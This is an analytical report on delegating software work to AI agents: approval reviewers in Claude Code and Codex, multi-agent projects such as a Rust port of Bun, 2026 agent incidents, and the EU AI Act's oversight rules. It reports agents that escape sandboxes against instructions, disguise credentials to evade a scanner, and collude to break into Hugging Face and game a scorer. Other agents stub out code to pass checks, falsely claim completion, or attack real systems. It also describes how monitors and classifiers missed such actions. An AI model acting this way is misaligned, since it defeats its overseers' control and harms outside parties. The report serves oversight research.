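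### Codex's version

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes only who answers approval requests. Codex still works inside its sandbox, and when an action needs to go outside it, a separate agent decides whether to approve it instead of the user.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips the reviewer | Reading, edits in the project folder, commands that narrow rules allow | Everything the sandbox permits, including commands |
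| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, project instructions and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools |
| When repeated refusals stop it | 3 in a row or 20 in a session; prompts return | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn; the turn ends |
| Overreach missed in the company's own first test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

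The miss rates can't be ranked, because OpenAI generated its test cases and Anthropic collected its from real sessions. The difference in coverage matters more. Codex's reviewer would never receive a request to delete a database file in the project folder, whereas in auto mode the delete command would go to the classifier. The sandbox is stronger at its boundary, because a Codex agent with the network off can't send data out unless a reviewer agrees, whereas auto mode on its own relies on a model's judgement. Claude Code users can get both kinds of protection by also turning on its sandbox.

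OpenAI also gives Codex's reviewer more context than Anthropic gives its classifier. The reviewer can check whether a job name came from a real list, and it can look up missing facts. But it also reads text that an outsider or the agent may have written to influence it. Anthropic found that more context made its classifier worse, but that result comes from one model and a small test set, so it may not hold for OpenAI's reviewer.

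In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests it received. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues say that, in general, Codex stops about 200 times less often than it does with manual approval. They caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

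### Smaller approvals and larger handovers

Under auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. Much of the increase comes directly from removing the approval prompts. But auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. If the programmer hasn't said whether amounts keep two decimal places or four, Claude is now more likely to decide without asking her.

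The classifier doesn't check such choices, because it judges only whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised. If the agent writes a refund module that rounds amounts wrongly, it does so through ordinary edits in the project folder, which pass without review. Under manual approval, the programmer would at least have had the edit on her screen, although the testers' record suggests she might have approved it anyway. Under auto mode, she has to find the mistake in the finished work, perhaps after the agent has built the monthly reports on top of it.

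A model can now review every risky command without taking up human time, while people review larger units of work. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at ten one evening and it worked until five. The classifier reviewed commands one by one through the night, and Zhou's next decision was about three finished pull requests.

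## Orchestrator agents that set subgoals for other agents

On large projects, AI increasingly divides the work as well as doing it. An orchestrator agent splits a goal into subgoals, and worker agents, also called subagents, carry them out. In 2026, three builders published detailed accounts of projects with many agents. One works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent, and the other two work at Anthropic, so each had an interest in a good result.

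In January, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described how Cursor's agents wrote a web browser from scratch. In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) covers the largest job. Claude translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

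| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divided the work | Planner agents | The workers, each choosing its own next task | Sumner set the stages; workflows handed out files and errors |
| What the person supplied | Written instructions | The goal, a few design choices, tests | Translation rules, a review procedure, an existing test suite |
| Agents at the peak | About 2,000 | 16 | About 64 |
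| Time | About a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens, no price given | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 at list prices |
| Size of the result | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million added lines |

### Cursor's planners and workers

Lin first had one agent write a plan for the browser and repeatedly told it to keep going, but it lost track of its work and often declared success far too early. He then tried a group of equal agents that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, and agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went long periods without progress.

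In Cursor's next design, planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin writes in a later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that an early version of this design moved only as fast as its slowest worker. He then combined planning and supervision in a single agent, which had so many duties that it stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to be finished when it wasn't.

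In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part in the same way. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, and knows nothing about the larger system. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task. Lin dropped the judge because the agents followed instructions well enough without it. He also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, since hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

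He even stopped requiring every change to work, because under that rule one small error could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. He accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a clean-up before release.

*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that an attempt to build the browser two days after Cursor's announcement produced 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits would cover only six minutes, so this check doesn't show that the browser never worked. But Cursor hadn't pointed readers to a working version, and its announcement gave the impression that the browser worked.

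A week later, in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin showed the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, didn't work because the agents had switched it off while they were still building support for it. Lin said he had never meant the browser for real use.

Cursor also had agents convert its own product from one web framework to another, a job more like the billing migration. The conversion took over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

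### A compiler without an orchestrator

Carlini gave 16 agents the same instructions and ran each in an endless loop inside a container, without permission prompts. At the start of each session, the agent chose its next task and claimed it by creating a small text file named after it. If two agents chose the same task, the version-control system made the second one choose again.

This is close to the flat structure that failed at Cursor. It probably worked better here because each claim covered a single task, so no agent had to wait for a file that all of them shared. The work was also easy to divide at first, because the compiler had hundreds of separate tests to pass and each agent could pick a different failing one.

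The arrangement broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the selected files, so agents could look for different bugs in different files. The agents chose their own tasks throughout, but a person worked out how to divide the job so that they could work in parallel again.

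Most of Carlini's effort went into tests, because Claude would solve whatever problem the tests described, even if it was the wrong one. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that did this. The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such shortcomings but only partly succeeded, and he thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

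Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it a milestone and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he doubted the compiler would work well on other programs. This criticism fits Carlini's account, in which the agents learned what he wanted mainly from the tests.

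### Porting Bun

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate it. He divided the job into stages: write a translation guide, translate all the files, fix the compiler's errors, get the main commands running, pass the tests and clean up. Each stage consisted of one or more workflows, which are scripts that start and coordinate many agents. He used about 50 workflows in all. In a typical one, one agent made a change, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

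Before any translation, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how the patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust. He read the resulting guide, then tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies. Later, when the goal was to get every part of the program to compile, some agents did so by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Because he corrected the workflow instead of the code, these changes applied to every agent that ran afterwards.

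Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks on the largest platform. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on the new version without translation. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running.

Sumner has since reported 19 regressions (things that worked before the port and broke because of it), which the tests evidently missed. All are now fixed. The day after Sumner published his account, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticised his reliance on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why the tests should be trusted with a million lines of unreviewed code if they had let so many bugs into the Zig version. Kelley isn't a neutral judge, since Bun had been one of the best-known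 projects in his language and the relationship ended badly.

His question has a partial answer. A port only has to behave like the original, which the tests check, and many of Bun's old bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler rejects in most code. But tests miss the same behavior after a port as before it, so they won't catch translation errors there. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, because two agents reviewed every change and Sumner read a lot of the code himself, though no person read all of it.

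Of the three projects, the port has had the most real use. The cloud company Prisma ran one of its memory-leak tests on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version's stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in his installation. Bun released it as a stable version later that summer.

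### Two task sizes in one project

Each of these projects has two task sizes, one for the piece a person hands to the whole system and one for the piece a single worker receives. Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours. That is about 120 hours per workflow across 50 workflows, or about four hours per file across 1,448 files. The pieces workers received were smaller still, since every file passed through several stages.

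According to METR's data, dividing work into small pieces only helps if each piece is checked. If Sumner had checked 6,000 hours of work himself in four-hour pieces, at fifteen minutes each, it would have taken him 375 hours, or more than nine full-time weeks. Other agents did the checking in these workflows, so using smaller pieces cost money but took very little of his time.

A person using an orchestrator spends most of their time on preparation. Suppose the billing programmer spends six hours writing tests, rules and limits for an orchestrator, then fifteen minutes looking at the result. For the forty-hour migration, this takes more of her time than handing over ten modules one by one, which takes two and a half hours. The orchestrator would save her time only on projects of more than a hundred hours, or if she already had good tests, as Sumner did, and didn't have to find or write them,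 as Carlini did.

The calculation leaves out the time Sumner spent supervising. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions. Even if he worked twelve hours every day, that would be 132 hours, about 2% of the time he thinks people would have needed to do the job. That is still a lot of supervision for a system that didn't need approval for each step.

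Much of the person's remaining work is wording the instructions. Lin found that asking planners for "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 produced far more ambitious plans. Bans such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish what they started. When he told the system to implement the official web specifications, agents spent their time on features that few websites use. A programmer who gives one agent a vague instruction can correct it after the first odd result, but with hundreds of agents, many may have acted on it before she sees one.

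### What gets lost on the way down

A worker usually receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would appear, and treats it as one. This creates a problem for permissions, according to Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode, because the classifier evaluates an action against what the user asked for, and inside a worker's session the orchestrator's words look like the user's. Claude Code therefore checks a delegated task before the worker starts, while the classifier still has access to what the user wrote.

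In the billing migration, the programmer asks the orchestrator to move the data without losing any. The import fails halfway, and the orchestrator tells a worker to clear the customer tables so it can start again. The orchestrator means the half-filled tables in the new database. The worker, which knows only its own task, finds customer tables in the old database and empties them. It has followed its instructions and has seen nothing to suggest that the programmer would object.

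A check on authorisation could stop that, but it would not stop a subgoal that is harmless but wrong, and the three projects had more trouble with those. Lin had told the agents to build the browser from scratch, but they used outside software for several parts, including a ready-made page layout library. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine because it needed one to continue and other agents hadn't finished theirs. The decision was reasonable for that task but went against the purpose of the project. Lin blamed his own instructions because he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. A later run with an explicit list corrected this.

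One of Bun's 19 regressions shows how a planned change can get lost between stages. An agent translating the code that stores long file names didn't have the right size for a block of memory, so it put in 64 and left a comment saying a later phase would supply the real value. The original size was 2,048 in some cases. No later agent's task included acting on the comment, so the size stayed at 64, and the limit on stored names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

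Losses also add up with each handover. If, for illustration, each handover preserves a condition 90% of the time, the condition reaches a worker under a single orchestrator 81% of the time, counting the person's own handover, and 73% of the time with a subplanner in between. An orchestrator can raise the 90% rate by copying the user's exact words into each task. Tests and automatic checks avoid the problem because they apply to the result regardless of what the worker was told.

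In Cursor's newer system, agents record decisions in shared design documents so that every agent can find the intentions behind them, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Code that depends on a decision references the document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. This keeps the reason for a decision attached to the code, though a valid reference doesn't prove that the code follows the decision. Cursor also gave reviewers different amounts of information. One saw everything the worker had done, another only its output, and a third only the code as a whole.

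### When several agents do better than one

None of the three builders ran the same project with a single agent for comparison. The closest comparison is a later project by Cursor's critic, embedding-shapes, who directed one Codex agent for three days and got a 20,000-line program that displays web pages without using outside Rust libraries (Willison, 2026). The results aren't equivalent, since Cursor's swarm wrote about 1.6 million lines for a browser that attempts far more. But the smaller project suggests that much of the swarm's output wasn't necessary for displaying a simple page. A person also chose the next step throughout the smaller project.

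*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments, using models from 2025, that compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents. The experiments covered 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, all with the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions about revenue, costs and competitors, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

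How the agents were organised also affected how errors spread. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. With a central coordinator the figure was 4.4, because the coordinator could catch some mistakes before combining the results. This favours an orchestrator over a loose group, but both arrangements still made errors worse than using a single agent.

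Groups of agents also stopped helping once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. This threshold is a rough guide, because it comes from a statistical model that explains only about half of the variation in the results. If it holds generally, better models will make orchestration unnecessary for more and more small jobs, leaving it useful mainly for jobs too large or too hard for one agent. An agent with a forty-hour horizon would complete most four-hour billing modules alone, so assigning a team of agents to each module would probably be wasteful.

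Anthropic got a larger gain with a system that used more tokens. In its 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent with several subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on one web-browsing benchmark. So part of the advantage of several agents is that together they can use more tokens than fit in one agent's context window. When Kim and colleagues held the token budget fixed, the remaining effect of using several agents was sometimes negative.

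Anthropic's research system also had trouble with loose instructions. When the lead agent gave subagents only a short description of the topic, the shortage of computer chips, one researched the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Longer instructions that gave each subagent a clear objective and boundaries reduced the problem.

In both the experiments and the projects, the structure worked when the task could be split into separate pieces. Bun's files and the compiler's failing tests were mostly separate, and the groups made fast progress on them. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single connected problem, and 16 agents did no better than one until Carlini found a way to split it.

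### What a person can see from the top

A person who looks only at the finished product will notice some bad subgoals quickly. Anyone who opened a modern website in Cursor's browser would see that JavaScript was off. Other faults take longer to appear. The first simple version of the browser had a design that couldn't support a full browser, which Lin discovered only when he tried to extend it. The wrong memory size in Bun affected only very large projects. Damage outside the product, such as one agent erasing another's unfinished work, may leave no sign in the final code. Sumner could correct it because he was following the run.

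It isn't practical for a person to read all the code that agents write. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read the million lines added to Bun, which is a third of the time the port was supposed to save. At Cursor's peak rate, a person would have had less than four seconds to read each commit.

The subgoals are much shorter. When Lin demonstrated the part of his system that worked on page styling, it had been running for nearly 46 hours and showed 9 planners and 343 tasks, each with a short title. At ten seconds each, a person could read all the titles in about an hour. Claude Code users readily reject plans, which suggests that people may judge work better at this level.

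Reading the task list is useful only if the operator can act on it. Lin told Willison that he could stop a run but not steer it, so an operator who disliked one task would have to abandon the whole run or let it continue. Sumner could change a workflow and resume it, and he made most of his corrections that way.

Titles also don't show the decisions a worker makes inside its task. The billing programmer would probably see "delete old tables after import" and ask whether anyone had checked the copy, but "convert refund amounts" would look fine to her even if the worker was about to round every refund down.

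## Long-running agents that overstepped, and the pauses of 2026

An operator who reads only task titles can also miss an agent that abandons its task to do something else. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did this during runs that lasted many hours or days, and both companies paused some of their work in response. If harm leads people to delegate smaller tasks, task sizes should have fallen in the months after these incidents.

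### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was trying it out in limited internal use. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, it often looked for a way past them, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

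In one run, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. The sandbox had contained earlier models only because they gave up on the GitHub step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

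After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

### Checking one action at a time

In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private answers to its problem when a scanner blocked it for using a credential. The model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it, and told the user why it had done so. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

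The same thing could happen in the billing migration even if the agent disguised nothing. Suppose the agent is allowed to copy customer records into a test file, attach test files to error reports, and send error reports to the database's supplier. A reviewer who judged each action alone could reasonably approve all three, and the supplier would still end up with the customers' data.

OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the whole run. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had remembered them less well as runs got longer. It then restored limited access.

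To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out. The attempt did no harm, but a monitor should catch it.

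A monitor of sequences also has a weakness: by the time a sequence looks suspicious, part of it has already happened. A permission check avoids this by reviewing each action before it runs, so the programmer would still need one for an irreversible step, such as deleting the old billing database. The reviewers in auto mode and Codex fall between the two, since they can see the agent's earlier actions but rule on one action at a time.

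### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. The same day, it found evidence that during tests without that monitoring, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of them, intending each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found one another through a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

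Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They kept going because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

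One agent took on the role of orchestrator without being appointed and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it. Another agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, then went ahead when a third agent posted "GO" on the board. Like the workers in an orchestrated project, it treated another agent's message as permission. Some agents refused to join the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part.

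People had several chances to stop the agents, as the two companies' timelines and the technical report by OpenAI show.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed, but the significance did not reach the leaders of the later response |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced this to the test and advised that they need not stop it |
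| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed exposed credentials |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert and began stopping the test |

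Hugging Face shut the agents out about five days after the first message on the new board, and OpenAI stopped the test about eleven days after that message. Many runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of every main coordinator METR identified, but METR doesn't know why.

OpenAI's staff had looked at this activity before the attack, but they treated it as separate security faults and fixed each one without recognising what the agents were doing across all of them. More frequent human checks would have helped only if someone had connected the events.

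OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Because the company set how long the agents could reason, this is better evidence about the effect of length than studies in which users choose their own task sizes. But many of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents with solvable tasks may have much less reason to stray from them as they work longer.

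METR's team had six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A person would struggle to review a run of 70,000 messages unaided, since reading it at ten seconds per message would take 194 hours.

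### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it eventually found four incidents. In an outside partner's cybersecurity tests, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later assessed that each run contained 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns. The agents worked alone in each incident, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

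In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly described its environment as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model usually continued.

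The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that one incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It later found an older case, from January, that its first search had missed.

Anthropic then tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied closely. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. This somewhat supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

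OpenAI made similar claims after its own incident. It says its current monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach, and that Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they would recognise this case more easily than a new one. An alert also isn't enough by itself, since staff had one on 27 June and let the test continue.

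### What stopped and what came back

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because it might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had made such a commitment over cyber risks before. It added that in February Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause training of models it couldn't control. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in mid-August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its published safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had already halted some of its training for several weeks.

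OpenAI set out its terms for resuming in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic set out its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Work paused | How long | Main terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
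| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A classifier that watches for escape attempts; manual review of some environments |
| Anthropic: outside firms' cyber tests | Resumed by 31 August | Sealed sandbox, stated limits, live monitoring, and a check that the task can be solved |

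These terms mostly govern what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. None of them limits how long an agent may work or how large a task it may receive. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors find a problem, as long as the long-running model took to find its way out of the sandbox. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

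OpenAI announced another pause in September after an agent in training got past a network restriction to question an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had tools. Days later, it was reported to have shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

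At the start of that month, OpenAI had reported much better results for the original Astra. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, it never went after forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 56% of tests. Good behaviour in one version of a model evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next.

OpenAI kept giving its agents long tasks. The success rates it published in November include research tasks from October that would take a person four to eight hours. Those figures don't show whether the models paused in September were back in use.

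### Size, checks or timing

The pauses clearly changed the timing of training and releases. They also changed the checks in a lasting way, because both companies now monitor agents where they previously relied mainly on sandboxes. There is little sign that the pauses made delegated tasks smaller.

Consumer tools moved towards fewer human approvals in the same weeks. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, while some of its own training environments were still paused. The pauses and the new default are less contradictory than they look, because the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and both companies concluded that automated reviewers would have caught much of the behaviour. Human approval had also performed poorly, both in Anthropic's study of paid testers and at OpenAI on 27 June.

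The usage figures don't show whether people became more cautious. The data on large requests to Codex ends in May, before the attack. OpenAI's researchers were still delegating heavily in mid-August, but they may have been delegating less than before the incident. A better test would compare the sizes of tasks given to the same models each month from June to December, separately for company researchers and customers.

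One change does affect task size directly. OpenAI also monitors Astra in its public products, and the monitor can pause a task until the user reviews an action. Through the API, the task stops instead. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. A programmer who hands over the whole forty-hour migration might therefore have to make a decision at a point she didn't choose.

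OpenAI is also training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible. Earlier models tended to give up, which limited how far they could stray, and more persistent models lack that limit. Without a password for the old database, an older billing agent would probably have gone back to the programmer, while a more persistent one might look for another way in. If the training works, the agent will stop and ask her for the password, and she will have less reason to cut the migration into smaller pieces beforehand.

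## Human oversight as a legal duty: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own terms for resuming work after the 2026 incidents, and either company can relax its terms if monitoring becomes too expensive. A law could set a minimum level of human involvement that companies may not cut to save money. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, attempts this by requiring companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. With one exception, it does not specify how much work the AI may do between checks.

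### Which systems the duty covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. Or it can serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

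Moving a billing program to a new database is on neither list, so Article 14 would not cover the programmer and her agent. Nor would it cover most of the work for which coding tools have reduced their approval prompts.

Under the draft, if a company presents its general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk and the oversight duty applies. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's own examples promote them.

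Dividing the work among AI systems doesn't avoid high-risk classification either. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission would assess several AI systems with a combined purpose as a whole, including systems of agents. An orchestrator that gives each worker agent a harmless fragment of a hiring decision would therefore still be part of a high-risk system. According to the draft's wording in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider also can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. A human role can only help to show that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory.

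### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The table paraphrases its specific requirements and adds what each one implies for task size.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Implication for task size |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | No limit, but a person must be able to follow the run |
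| 4(b) | The overseer can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | No limit |
| 4(c) | The overseer can interpret the output correctly | Each result must be clear enough to understand |
| 4(d) | The overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | A person must be able to reach single decisions, and to reach irreversible ones in time |
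| 4(e) | The overseer can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The agent needs safe stopping points, even if nobody uses them |
| 5 | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | One identification |

The requirements in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A more autonomous agent therefore needs stronger oversight, but the law does not set a number of hours or actions after which a person must check its work.

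The right to reverse an output comes closest to a general limit on delegation. If Article 14 covered the billing migration, it would be hard to defend letting an agent delete the old database without warning, because nobody could reverse the deletion. The same agent could rewrite all ten modules unwatched, since the programmer could restore the old code. Under the stop-button requirement, an agent halted halfway through copying the invoices would also have to leave the data intact.

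Article 14's warning about automation bias could support either small or large tasks, since people may defer to the agent both when it sends them a long series of prompts and when it summarizes one large result. The law requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of this tendency.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that make AI systems, and requires them to make oversight possible. Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to competent people. A provider could therefore meet its duty with a well-designed review screen even if a customer's staff approved outputs without checking them.

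Only the biometric rule specifies a unit of review, which is each match the operator acts on. If an operator wants to act on 300 matches a day and each check takes two minutes, the two checkers need 20 hours between them. The operator can reduce that time by acting on fewer matches or checking faster, but not by checking only a sample. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

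As with the votes in MAKER, a second checker adds little if both checkers make the same mistake, for instance because a poor photograph misleads them.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

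Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed and no longer depend on the standards being ready. But a system already on the market when its date arrives stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to public authorities. Agents change often, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

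There is little guidance on agents. The May draft is non-binding, covers only classification, and leaves compliance to later guidelines. Lawyers still described it as a draft in mid-November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents on 16 November as a possible topic for future work. The Commission is also consulting on a template for the assessment that certain deployers must complete before using a high-risk system. Article 27, which the template follows, requires these deployers to describe their human oversight measures.

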